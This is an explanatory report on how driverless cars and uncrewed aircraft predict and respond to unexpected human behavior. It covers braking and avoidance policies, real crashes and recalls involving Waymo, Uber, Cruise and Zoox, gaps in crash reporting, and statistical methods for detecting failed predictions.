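# How autonomous vehicles and aircraft should respond when nearby humans act unpredictably

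## What counts as unpredictable behavior, and what can the machine do about it?

A driverless car runs on an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board and flies either under remote control or on its own software. Both choose their movements by forecasting what nearby people will do in the next few seconds, whether those people are pedestrians at the curb, drivers in the next lane, or pilots of light aircraft near an airfield. The forecast fails when someone does something that the software treated as very unlikely or left out altogether. *Humans Remain a Threat to Automated Driving* (Abuelsamid, 2018) quotes Chris Urmson, the former head of Google's self-driving car project, who put predicting people's "weird" behavior among the hardest parts of the work.

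### Sensing, predicting, planning, acting

The software of a driverless car repeats a loop of four steps. Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* describes this loop for Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The software first uses data from cameras, radar, heat-sensing cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to identify cars, cyclists and pedestrians and work out how fast and where each is moving. A neural network then takes in a top-down picture of the scene, with about 60 layers of information (one might mark whether a pedestrian is holding a phone), and predicts possible paths for every moving thing up to about 8 seconds ahead. A planner uses these predictions to choose the car's own path, and the controls steer and brake to follow it. New sensor data update the predictions every tenth of a second.

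A prediction in this sense is a list of possible paths and their probabilities, written $(\tau_1, p_1), \dots, (\tau_K, p_K)$ for one pedestrian. Each $\tau$ is a path with times attached, each $p$ is its probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Predictors give several paths because, as *Data-Driven Trajectory Prediction via Probabilistic Modes and Constrained Optimization* (2026) explains, a person's past motion may not reveal their intent. For example, if a woman has walked halfway across a two-lane street, a predictor might give 93% to her walking on, 6% to her stopping and 1% to her turning back.

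If she does turn back, that is a deviation, meaning behavior to which the machine's prediction had given little or no probability. If turning back was on the list of predicted paths at 1%, it can rise to 80% within a few updates, and the planner will have been accounting for it all along. The planner can't account for a path missing from the list, and the software may keep fitting her movements to the wrong paths unless a separate test detects the mismatch.

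People also react to the car, which further complicates the loop. Zoox's engineers have been working on letting the planner query the predictor about how others would react to each move the car might make. Waymo divides the work differently. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one learned model both predicts other road users and generates the car's path, and a separate onboard layer checks the result. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. Neither account reports how often the layer rejects a path.

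### Five kinds of deviation

People use "unpredictable" for at least five situations, and the remedy depends on which one the machine is in.

One kind of unpredictable behavior is breaking a rule. Code7700's *Big Sky Theory*, an article on a website for pilots, describes a hypothetical Cessna pilot who flies left-hand circuits at an airfield where everyone else flies right-hand ones, and meets another aircraft head-on. On the road, Waymo (2026) used a real event to build a simulation of its car evading a wrong-way driver. The machine can handle rule-breaking with a predictor that assigns some probability to illegal paths.

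Other behavior is legal but rare, such as standing beside a crosswalk without crossing. *3CSim* (2024), a set of unusual scenarios for testing driving software, includes this case because many models infer that a pedestrian intends to cross from how close they are to the crosswalk. More varied training data should help.

A third kind of unpredictable person emerges from behind an obstruction. On January 23, 2026, in Santa Monica, California, a 9-year-old crossed quickly between two stopped cars into the path of a Waymo vehicle traveling at 17 mph and reported minor injuries, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). A predictor can't assign paths to a child the sensors haven't detected, but it can estimate the probability that some child will appear. NHTSA, the US road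 safety regulator, noted other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which are relevant to that estimate. The vehicle's main way to protect people in such cases is to drive more slowly.

Some human behavior seems unpredictable only because the machine's software misread it, and better forecasting of human whims would not fix that. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept switching its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded its record of her movement with each switch. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* describes a less serious example, in which Waymo software could wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle being towed at an odd angle.

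Finally, the machine may provoke the behavior. *Empowering Autonomous Shuttles with Next-Generation Infrastructure* (2024) reports that when an automated shuttle ran at a three-day trade fair, pedestrians crossed against a red light in 65 of 208 crossings, mostly to test the shuttle. *Consensus-Aware AV Behavior* (2025) examined 23 cases in which pedestrians hesitated in front of a turning vehicle, nine of them involving automated vehicles. In several of the nine, the pedestrian began to slow just as the vehicle entered the intersection, though the vehicle made no sudden move. Human drivers often slowed earlier, which may have signaled that they meant to yield. Nine cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a smooth, steady approach can cause hesitation that the vehicle's software then fails to predict.

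Real events often fall under two of these headings. The woman in Tempe was crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software's design did not account for jaywalkers, so rule-breaking and misreading compounded each other. The woman who turns back in the middle of the street is harder to classify. She may have turned back because she dropped her keys, which is legal but rare, or because the car's constant speed frightened her.

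### Three policies and one pedestrian

The car on that street is traveling at 25 mph, or 11.2 meters per second, and is 30 meters away when the pedestrian, having already crossed its lane, stops at the center line. At a deceleration of 7 meters per second squared, the limit Uber had set for its test car's automated braking, the car needs 1.6 seconds and 9 meters to stop, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up. It can therefore travel another 21 meters, for 1.9 seconds, before it must brake to stop short of her path. A predictor like Zoox's can refresh about nineteen times in that period. If she walks straight back at 1.4 meters per second, an ordinary walking speed, she clears a 3.5-meter lane in 2.5 seconds, just before the car would arrive if it held its speed, but if she hesitates for a second first, she will be in front of it.

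One policy is to *defer*, which means giving way to the other party or handing the decision to a human supervisor. A car that gives way brakes to a halt and stays there until the pedestrian has left the road, so it doesn't need to predict correctly which way she will go. But she may be waiting for the car to pass, and then neither moves. People also learn that they can walk out in front of a car that always yields. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe the result as the Freezing Robot Problem, in which a machine yields so much that it stops making progress. A human supervisor can do little within 1.9 seconds, but can help once the car has stopped. In Santa Monica, a remote Waymo agent directed the car to the curb after the collision.

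The second policy is to *act conservatively*, which means choosing movements that stay safe across a wide range of things the other party might do, even if this slows progress. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) gives a precise version. At each step, the planner looks for a "hopeful" plan, one that makes progress, and accepts it only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step for every position that others could reach by then. If it finds none, the car follows the fallback saved from the previous step. A safe path always exists if the car starts out safe and the calculation never underestimates where people could go. On the example street, this car may keep its speed for now because it can still stop. It has to slow as it nears the 9-meter mark, even if she seems likely to stay put, but it doesn't have to wait for her to leave the road. It can creep forward at 5 mph,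 since it can stop from that speed in about 40 centimeters.

To *keep optimizing* is to continue to choose the action with the best expected result, with the other party's unpredictability included as probabilities. This requires a common unit for delay and harm. Soni and Fox use seconds, and they would expect people to equate a real collision with a delay of millions of seconds. Suppose a collision counts as one million seconds and stopping for her counts as five. At the last point where the car can still stop, holding speed is better only if the probability of hitting her is below five in a million. No predictor could justify such a low probability for someone who has just stopped in the middle of the road, so the optimizing car slows down as well.

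All three policies brake for a pedestrian this alarming, but they differ on when to move off again and how to treat the far more common people who are merely standing near the road. Anyone on a sidewalk could step out, so a planner that guards against every such step must slow for them all, while an optimizing planner slows according to how likely the step is. *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (2026) measured the difference in a simulation with 20 pedestrians per kilometer, 5% of whom crossed. A planner working from a single hypothesis averaged 7.8 meters per second. One that planned two branches, for crossing and not crossing, averaged 10.7 and could still stop if somebody crossed. With perfect knowledge of who would cross, the average was 12.6. When 25% crossed, the two-branch planner's advantage shrank, with an average of 7.45 against 5.83 for the single-hypothesis planner.

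Like many current designs, the branching planner draws on both of the last two policies. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of such methods, argues that while another driver's choice is still open, the planner must prepare for either outcome, whatever the estimated probability of a cut-in. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) tested such a mixture on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. Planning for the worst case throughout gave a collision rate of 0.19%. Planning for the worst case only until the possible futures diverged, and by probabilities after that, gave 0.07%. It seems odd that the most cautious rule did not have the lowest collision rate, but recorded traffic cannot react to the planned path, which may have affected the result. This limitation is why Waymo considers replayed data insufficient for testing.

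### When stopping is not an option

All of these responses depend on braking. A car stopped in its lane may annoy people or be hit from behind, but its own speed no longer adds to the danger, and it can wait while the person in front decides what to do. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in flight because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. It can give way only by turning, climbing or descending, and choosing among these requires guessing what the other pilot will do.

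Aviation engineers call the aircraft under control the ownship and the one it must avoid the intruder. In Code7700's example, two aircraft flying at 200 and 100 knots close at 300 knots, or 154 meters per second. *Pilots' Role in Collision Avoidance* (2022), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, estimates that 12.5 seconds pass between a pilot first seeing an intruder and the ownship starting to respond. That includes five seconds to recognize the collision course and four to decide which way to turn. In 12.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by 1.9 kilometers. The pilot also gets little warning, because an aircraft on a collision course seems to stay motionless in the windshield for a long time and then suddenly grows larger.

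Software can cut most of the human share of that delay, but it can't do much about the 2 seconds the FAA allows for the aircraft to respond, or about the time the maneuver takes. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Descending 100 feet at 1,500 feet per minute takes 4 seconds. So even with an instant decision, the avoiding aircraft needs about 6 seconds, during which the two aircraft get more than 900 meters closer. The car on the example street needed 1.6 seconds and 9 meters.

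Multirotors, the small drones with several propellers, fall between the two because they can slow down or hover. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that studies of speed changes for such aircraft found limited benefit in the last moments before a collision, and possibly more benefit earlier, for keeping aircraft apart. One reason may be that, in the head-on example, the other aircraft would still be approaching at 200 knots even if the 100-knot aircraft could stop in midair.

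Aircraft can't brake as cars do, so aviation starts earlier, with three layers of protection. The first is planning, such as assigning odd altitudes to eastbound aircraft and even altitudes to westbound ones. The second is separation, in which air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart, or pilots do so by eye where no controller is in charge. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look out, so it needs a detect and avoid (DAA) function. The third is collision avoidance, which Katz and colleagues describe as acting mostly in the final minute. ICAO's *The Role of Collision Avoidance in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, says this last layer must not depend on the equipment that provides separation, because it has to work when separation has failed. Planners also must not count on it when they calculate whether separation is safe enough.

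## What happened when people did something driverless cars did not expect?

A car's failures are easier to study than an aircraft's because a car can stop. Investigators can work out how fast the car was going, when its software detected the person, and whether it still had room to brake. Cameras recorded much of the collision on January 23, 2026, when a Waymo vehicle hit a 9-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

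### A child between stopped cars

The Waymo vehicle had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and had nobody aboard. It turned left onto 24th Street and headed north past five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. NTSB investigators found from the video that the girl got out of the fifth car by its right rear door. She then moved toward the front of that car and crossed quickly behind the next car in the queue, a Chevrolet Suburban. Police said she was outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard on duty, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*.

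Waymo does not appear to have published what its software predicted. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, so it had no predicted path for her before then. The only public clue to how much weight it gave to the possibility of a hidden child is the vehicle's speed, which was 17 mph where the limit was 25 mph. But the vehicle had recently turned a corner, so it may have been below the limit because it was still accelerating.

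The vehicle braked hard and, according to Waymo, slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her near its front right headlight. The NTSB's preliminary report gives the 17 mph figure but no impact speed. She fell, walked to the curb and reported minor injuries. The vehicle stopped almost immediately, and a remote Waymo agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911.

Waymo does not appear to have linked any software change to the collision. Five days afterward, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a defect investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles. According to its opening file, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency is investigating whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. It also plans to examine how the software behaves in and around school zones, whether it keeps to posted speed limits,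 and what it did after the impact. California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also reviewed the crash, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. By early September 2026, the NTSB had not given a probable cause.

### Why two miles per hour mattered

Waymo's two speeds are enough for a rough calculation. If a car brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v_0$ over a distance $d$, its remaining speed $v$ is given by

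$$v^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad.$$

Assume a deceleration of 8 meters per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. Slowing from 17 mph (7.6 meters per second) to 6 mph (2.7 meters per second) then takes about 3.2 meters. A car that starts braking at 15 mph stops in about 2.8 meters, so it would have come to rest just short of the girl. Over the same 3.2 meters, other starting speeds give these results:

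| Speed when braking starts | Speed after 3.2 meters |
|---|---|
| 15 mph | Stopped, with 35 centimeters to spare |
| 16 mph | 2 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph |
| 20 mph | 12 mph |
| 25 mph | 19 mph |

A small difference in speed at the start becomes a large one at the end because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last stretch. At first it covers each meter too quickly for the brakes to slow it much.

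These figures are illustrative, because real brakes take a moment to build up force, the true deceleration is not public, and the girl was moving. But the comparison between 15 and 17 mph does not depend on the assumed 8 meters per second squared, since a different constant rate would change both distances in the same proportion. Whatever that rate was, a car that began braking at the same spot from below about 15.9 mph would have stopped in time. A delay before the brakes take hold would help the slower car further, since it would travel less far during the delay. The girl was crossing from the vehicle's left and made contact near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its front, and a car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without stopping fully.

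The 15 mph figure was the limit in a school zone that ended about 40 feet (12 meters) before the crash site, though the children and the queue of cars extended past the end of the zone. A car that left the zone at 15 mph and accelerated gently, at about 0.7 meters per second squared, would have reached 17 mph by the time it had to brake. So the vehicle may have obeyed every posted limit and still have been going slightly too fast for what came out from behind the Suburban.

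Holding 15 mph for another 100 meters would have added less than two seconds to the trip. Doing so on every street with cars along it would add much more, since a kilometer takes 149 seconds at 15 mph and 89 at 25. To limit the delay, the software would have to distinguish streets where a hidden child is fairly likely from those where one is merely possible. Here it could have considered the school, the morning drop-off hour and the line of stopped cars. Waymo says an attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, but that comparison starts at the moment of surprise and doesn't address how fast the car should have been going before it.

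### Wrong about someone in plain view

In Santa Monica the sensors could not detect the girl until the last moment. In four other collisions the other party was in view, but the software wrongly predicted what would happen next. Three of those four involved systems that the companies have since given up or changed. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, General Motors stopped funding robotaxis at its subsidiary Cruise in late 2024, and Waymo replaced the software involved in its collision within weeks.

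The most thoroughly investigated case is the Uber collision in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists it as a crash of a "developmental" system, with a safety driver in the test car. The car hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road at night. It first detected her from more than 100 meters away, but because the software kept relabeling her, as described earlier, it did not settle on a predicted path into the car's lane until very late. At about 43 mph, with Uber's braking limit of 7 meters per second squared, the car needed roughly 26 meters to stop.

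According to the NTSB's full accident report, the software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 23 meters left. Uber had set it to wait one second before acting, to avoid braking for false alarms. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the software would instead sound an alert and slow gently while the safety driver took over. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. The car hit and killed Herzberg at 39 mph. By the formula above, full braking over those last 23 meters would have cut the impact speed to about 15 mph.

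Uber later removed the one-second wait, allowed hard braking to soften a crash the car could not avoid, and made the software keep an object's movement history when its label changed. The earlier design had in effect left the response to a human with a fraction of a second remaining, which was too little time to do anything useful.

On June 3, 2022, a Cruise vehicle in San Francisco was turning left across oncoming traffic when a car approached in the right-turn lane at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone. According to Cruise's recall filing, the software predicted that the car would turn right, into the Cruise vehicle's path, and braked hard partway through its own turn to avoid it. The other driver went straight and hit the Cruise vehicle. People in both cars were treated for minor injuries. Cruise updated the software a month later and recalled 80 vehicles.

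On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backward and sat at an angle, partly in a traffic lane and partly in the center turn lane. A Waymo vehicle behind it hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo vehicle hit the same pickup, according to a Waymo statement that Autonomous Vehicle International reprinted. Neither Waymo vehicle had riders, and Waymo reported only minor damage.

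Waymo told NHTSA that the problem arose when a towed vehicle's rear axle was steered well to one side, so the vehicle stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following straight behind it. Vehicles usually travel in the direction they point, which is probably why the software misjudged one that was moving at an angle to its heading. Waymo had new software ready on December 20 and finished installing it on January 12, 2024. The later recall covered 444 vehicles, according to NHTSA.

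The most recent of these failures happened in Las Vegas on April 8, 2025, when a passenger car slowly approached an empty Zoox robotaxi from the side. Zoox's software expected the car to keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the driver stopped to let the robotaxi through, and the two collided without injuring anyone. Zoox paused operations for several days, changed its software and recalled 270 vehicles. In the recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029*, Zoox traced the cause to "an inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds over 40 mph, especially about cars that creep forward from driveways and then stop.

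From 40 mph, a car needs about 20 meters to stop at the deceleration assumed above, seven times as far as from 15 mph. A faster car also has to commit to a maneuver earlier. Zoox's robotaxi steered into a space that would be free only if the other driver kept moving, and Cruise's vehicle stopped where it would be safe only if the other driver turned. In Las Vegas, slowing earlier and staying in lane might have left enough room whether or not the other driver kept moving, but the published filing doesn't give the distances needed to check this.

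### When another crash enters the car's path

On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The robotaxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Events up to that point were nearly impossible to predict, but the robotaxi's next action resulted from an assumption in its software.

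An automated driving system that cannot continue performs a fallback, which brings the car to a stable, stopped state known as a "minimal risk condition", or more plainly a "fallback stop". The design may require the car to leave the traffic lane first. Cruise's software mistook the impact for a side collision and began to pull over. The woman was underneath the robotaxi, which dragged her about 20 feet before its final stop. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed the software so that they would remain stopped after a crash of this kind, but California suspended its driverless permits, and the company never regained its position.

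Nearly three years later, a fatal crash in Dallas began in much the same way. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an unoccupied Waymo robotaxi. Waymo and Dallas police said the robotaxi had slowed, but that alone doesn't establish what the software predicted, whether it could have reacted earlier, or which impact was fatal.

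Zoox found a related weakness in its own software in May 2025. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), says that in rare cases the software could lose track of a person lying right beside a vehicle that was stationary or moving at less than half a meter per second, and the vehicle could then drive off. Zoox considered losing track of the person highly unlikely at higher speeds, and added that if a collision had put the person there, a separate system would detect the impact and alert its remote staff. Such a separate check matters because, as Cruise's crash had shown, software that has just failed to foresee a collision may also be wrong about where the person ended up.

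Staying put can also hurt someone. In November 2025, a Waymo vehicle in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until emergency crews lifted its right side, and the passenger went to the hospital with moderate injuries, KQED reports. Waymo says the teenager opened the door while the vehicle was traveling at 35 mph and tried to get out before it had stopped. The passenger said the vehicle had told him to get out, though it was in the middle of the street. A "never move after contact" rule would have helped the woman in San Francisco but not this passenger, so choosing the right response requires the vehicle to detect where the person's body is, or a remote human to find out.

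Shortly before 6 a.m. on July 26, 2026, a driver on Venice Boulevard in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, then swerved into the opposite lane and ran into a Waymo robotaxi. Waymo gave this account to the press, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, as summarized in The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, adds that the other car crossed double yellow lines and hit the front left of the Waymo vehicle while the automated driving system was driving. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two riders in the Waymo reported injuries, one moderate and one minor.

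None of these accounts describes what Waymo's software predicted, whether the vehicle braked or steered, or any change made afterward. Stopping might not have prevented the collision, because the other car was moving too. The Waymo vehicle was briefly in a position similar to that of an aircraft, which can't rely on stopping to avoid a collision.

### Ordinary behavior, narrow repairs

Few of the people in these cases did anything strange. Herzberg walked steadily across a road. The driver in Las Vegas stopped to give way, as a careful driver should. The driver in San Francisco in 2022 was speeding and used the wrong lane, but human drivers encounter such behavior regularly. These people's actions count as unexpected because the software had given them too little weight, and Zoox said its own software was overconfident. Better sensors would have helped the Zoox robotaxi little, because it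 was already responding to the other car.

Most of the repairs were narrow as well. Waymo corrected its predictions for vehicles towed at an odd angle, and Zoox did so for cars that creep out of driveways and stop. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED that a fleet learns as it grows and "shouldn't repeat the same error twice." Sharing repairs across a fleet is an advantage over human drivers, who mostly learn from their own mistakes. But cars that share software also share its errors until a repair reaches them. In Phoenix, the second vehicle repeated the first one's mistake within minutes, nine days before the update.

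A recall may also fail to fix the problem. School officials in Austin, Texas, counted 19 times in the fall of 2025 when Waymo vehicles illegally passed school buses, though Riggs thought Waymo was not entirely to blame in all of them. Waymo issued a recall that December. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which checks whether an earlier recall was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Making a car follow a known traffic rule should be easier than correcting its predictions about people, so if this recall proves inadequate, a recall filing alone is weak evidence that a prediction failure has been fixed.

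### What crash reports leave out

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires US companies to report a crash to the federal government if an automated driving system was in use within the previous 30 seconds and the crash caused an injury or certain property damage, among other triggers. Since June 2025, reports of the most serious crashes have been due within five days and the rest monthly.

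Such reports can establish that a crash happened, but they often contain little about the decision that led to it. Waymo's report on the Santa Monica crash, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), lists a speed of 6 mph. Its narrative mentions hard braking but omits the school and the initial speed of 17 mph, the most important number in the braking calculation. The fields NHTSA describes cover the vehicle, the place, road conditions and a narrative, but there is no field for what the software predicted. Companies may also ask the agency to keep the narrative confidential.

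First accounts can be incomplete or wrong. NHTSA's opening file on Santa Monica described a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB later found from video that the Suburban was waiting in a queue. After the Los Angeles crash, *Waymo Critically Injures Driver in Crash* (2026) placed the critically injured person inside the Waymo vehicle, while Waymo reported that the pedestrian had the most serious injury. The Machine Record gives different federal report numbers for that crash in its text and its source list, which is a good reason to use registers to find NHTSA's data, not to replace it. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA about the 2023 crash omitted the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

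Most near misses go unrecorded. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a crosswalk in San Francisco's Noe Valley, and a Waymo robotaxi stopped within 13 feet of her. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that her father said the car had nearly run her over, and that Waymo replied that it would not have hit her. The distance alone doesn't show whether the car made a calm, planned stop or braked in an emergency. Its braking record would help show which, but the federal order did not require a report because there was no contact or injury.

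Crash counts also need to be compared with how much driving produced them. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report fleet size or miles driven, and it warns that its totals are not adjusted for either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US group funded by insurers, describes in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) how its researchers examined 736 crashes on public roads between 2021 and 2024 in which the automation was driving. They judged only 22% serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published its mileage.

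Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent overall. These figures are strong evidence about Waymo's driving as a whole in those years, but they don't isolate how the software responds when people act unexpectedly. It could respond well to surprising pedestrians, or its responses could be mediocre and the overall crash rate still low because it never speeds or dozes off.

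The useful measure here is the number of collisions per encounter in which someone did something the software had considered unlikely. Three collisions in 10,000 such encounters would be a much better record than three in 100, but a list of crashes would show three collisions either way. The list also omits successful responses. If a Waymo vehicle had been traveling at 15 mph on 24th Street and stopped 35 centimeters from the girl, no one would have had to file a report.

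## How can a machine tell that its prediction of a person has failed?

A car's software could count the encounters that crash reports omit, because it has both its prediction and a record of what the person did next. Comparing the two can also warn the planner that a prediction has failed while the car still has room to brake. The simplest method is to check how much probability the prediction gave to the person's actual movement.

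### Measuring surprise

Take again the woman who has walked halfway across a two-lane street, with a prediction of 93% for walking on, 6% for stopping and 1% for turning back. The surprise of an outcome $x$ is the negative logarithm of its probability:

$$S(x) = -\ln P(x)$$

Continuing to walk scores 0.07, stopping scores 2.8 and turning back scores 4.6. Because the scores are logarithmic, multiplying the probabilities of independent events corresponds to adding their scores. Two independent events with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of one in 10,000 and a combined score of 9.2.

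One high score is weak evidence that the predictor has failed. Even if the predictor is perfect, events it gives a 1% chance should happen about once in every hundred predictions. A car that tracks 20 people and updates ten times a second makes 200 comparisons a second, so it would record about two such events every second with nothing wrong. Three in a row from the same person would have a one-in-a-million chance if her movements were independent from one update to the next. They aren't fully independent, since someone who stumbles moves oddly for several tenths of a second, but a run of surprises is still much stronger evidence than one.

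The formula has two awkward properties on the road, as three Waymo researchers explain: Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*. Even the most likely outcome scores above zero. If a pedestrian at a busy corner has ten equally likely paths, each scores 2.3, though none of them should surprise anyone. The score also depends on how finely the software divides up the street, because the probability that someone stands in a particular square shrinks with the square. Their remedy is to subtract the score of the most likely outcome:

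$$R(x) = \ln \frac{\max_{x'} P(x')}{P(x)}$$

The ten equal paths now score zero, and turning back in the middle of the street scores 4.5. The size of the squares cancels out of the ratio.

A second measure, called Antithesis, compares an old and a new prediction about the same future moment. It counts only outcomes that used to look unlikely and have become more likely. This can give an earlier signal, since hard braking changes a car's expected future position before it has much effect on its current one. The researchers tried their measures on two events that Waymo vehicles had recorded: a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. Antithesis stayed at zero more of the time than an existing measure of changed beliefs, which is promising, but two selected events can't establish a false-alarm rate.

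All of these scores depend on how specific the prediction was. If the predictor had assigned a probability of one third to each of the woman's three options, $R$ would be zero whatever she did. Low surprise may therefore mean only that the prediction was too vague for her behavior to contradict it.

### Adding up the evidence

A standard way to accumulate evidence is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each new prediction error $e_t$, the monitor updates a running total:

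$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \ln\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right)$$

Here $f$ is the probability of an error of that size when the predictor is working, and $g$ is the probability after it has failed. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose the monitor only sorts movements into "surprising" and "ordinary", and that 10% of movements are surprising when the predictor works and 80% are when it has failed. Each surprising movement then adds $\ln(0.8/0.1)$, or 2.08, to the running total, and each ordinary one subtracts 1.50. With a threshold of 6, three surprising movements in a row trigger the alarm. Two surprising movements, one ordinary one and two more surprising ones also trigger it, as the total goes from 2.08 to 4.16, 2.65, 4.73 and 6.81. Without the floor at zero, an hour of good predictions would build up a large negative total, which would delay the alarm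 when the predictor did fail.

Choosing $f$ is difficult because the typical size of prediction errors can vary with the traffic. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested two predictors on three collections of recorded traffic and found that the errors fell into a low group and a high group. The high group made up 6% to 42% of the errors, depending on the predictor and the traffic. Downtown driving might produce mostly high errors and highway driving mostly low ones, so a threshold that suits one would be wrong for the other. Neither the number of road users nor their speeds reliably indicated a switch between groups. Guo and Su therefore propose a version of CUSUM that infers the group from the error itself and adjusts the threshold to match.

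CUSUM can reveal that errors have grown without giving any idea of what the other person is doing. Galceran, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Multipolicy decision-making for autonomous driving via changepoint-based behavior prediction*, start instead from a list of seven ordinary maneuvers, such as following a lane, turning left or yielding. Their software keeps the last 30 seconds of another vehicle's movement and looks for changepoints, the moments when the best explanation switches from one maneuver to another. For each stretch between changepoints, it simulates the maneuvers and measures how closely the vehicle followed them. It then calculates a normality score:

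$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}(\kappa + 2)\,S$$

$S$ is the average fit of the best maneuver over all the stretches. $\kappa$ is a statistic that is high when one maneuver dominates the history and approaches −2 when the history is spread over many. A vehicle therefore scores low if no maneuver on the list fits it, or if the best fit keeps changing. The software treats a vehicle as anomalous when its score is less than half the lowest score among previously recorded normal vehicles. At the test intersection, that lowest score was 0.1233, so the alarm threshold was about 0.06.

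The test correctly separated three cars from two bicycles that crossed from the sidewalk and a bus that made a very wide turn. Six trajectories are too few to estimate an error rate. The test flagged the bus because the list had no maneuver like its turn, not because the bus was driven recklessly. The flag is still useful to a planner, since it shows that the usual predictions don't apply to this vehicle. But because $S$ is an average, a driver who has followed three maneuvers perfectly and then swerves may keep a fairly good score for some time.

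### Spotting an unfamiliar scene

Methods that measure accumulated surprise can detect a failed prediction only after the person has moved. Other methods can raise an alarm before anyone does anything odd, because they check for distribution shift. This is a difference between the situations in a model's training data and those it is now used in.

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compares four rules for deciding when to switch from a learned predictor to a cruder one that assumes drivers want to make progress, keep to their lanes and avoid collisions.

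One rule used an ensemble of five copies of the predictor, each trained from different random settings, and switched when their forecasts of where a vehicle would end up diverged. Another used a generative model of the training data, which learned to produce artificial driving histories while a second network learned to tell them from real ones. If the second network rejected a new history, the rule classed it as unfamiliar. The third rule used a classifier trained to recognize the predictor's bad forecasts, defined as those with errors more than two standard deviations above average. The last rule compared the forecast with what the driver then did, and switched if the forecast had given that behavior too low a probability.

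Each forecast covered 30 time steps. The researchers tested the rules on roundabout exits missing from the training data, on new maps, and on position data with added noise. The table gives the average position error in meters.

| Rule | New exits | New maps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned predictor only | 2.96 | 1.69 | 7.09 |
| Cruder predictor only | 0.80 | 1.06 | 1.04 |
| Ensemble | 1.27 | 0.94 | 2.27 |
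| Generative model | 0.91 | not reported | 1.46 |
| Classifier | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1.06 |
| Watching the driver for 5 steps | 0.82 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Watching the driver for 30 steps | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.90 |

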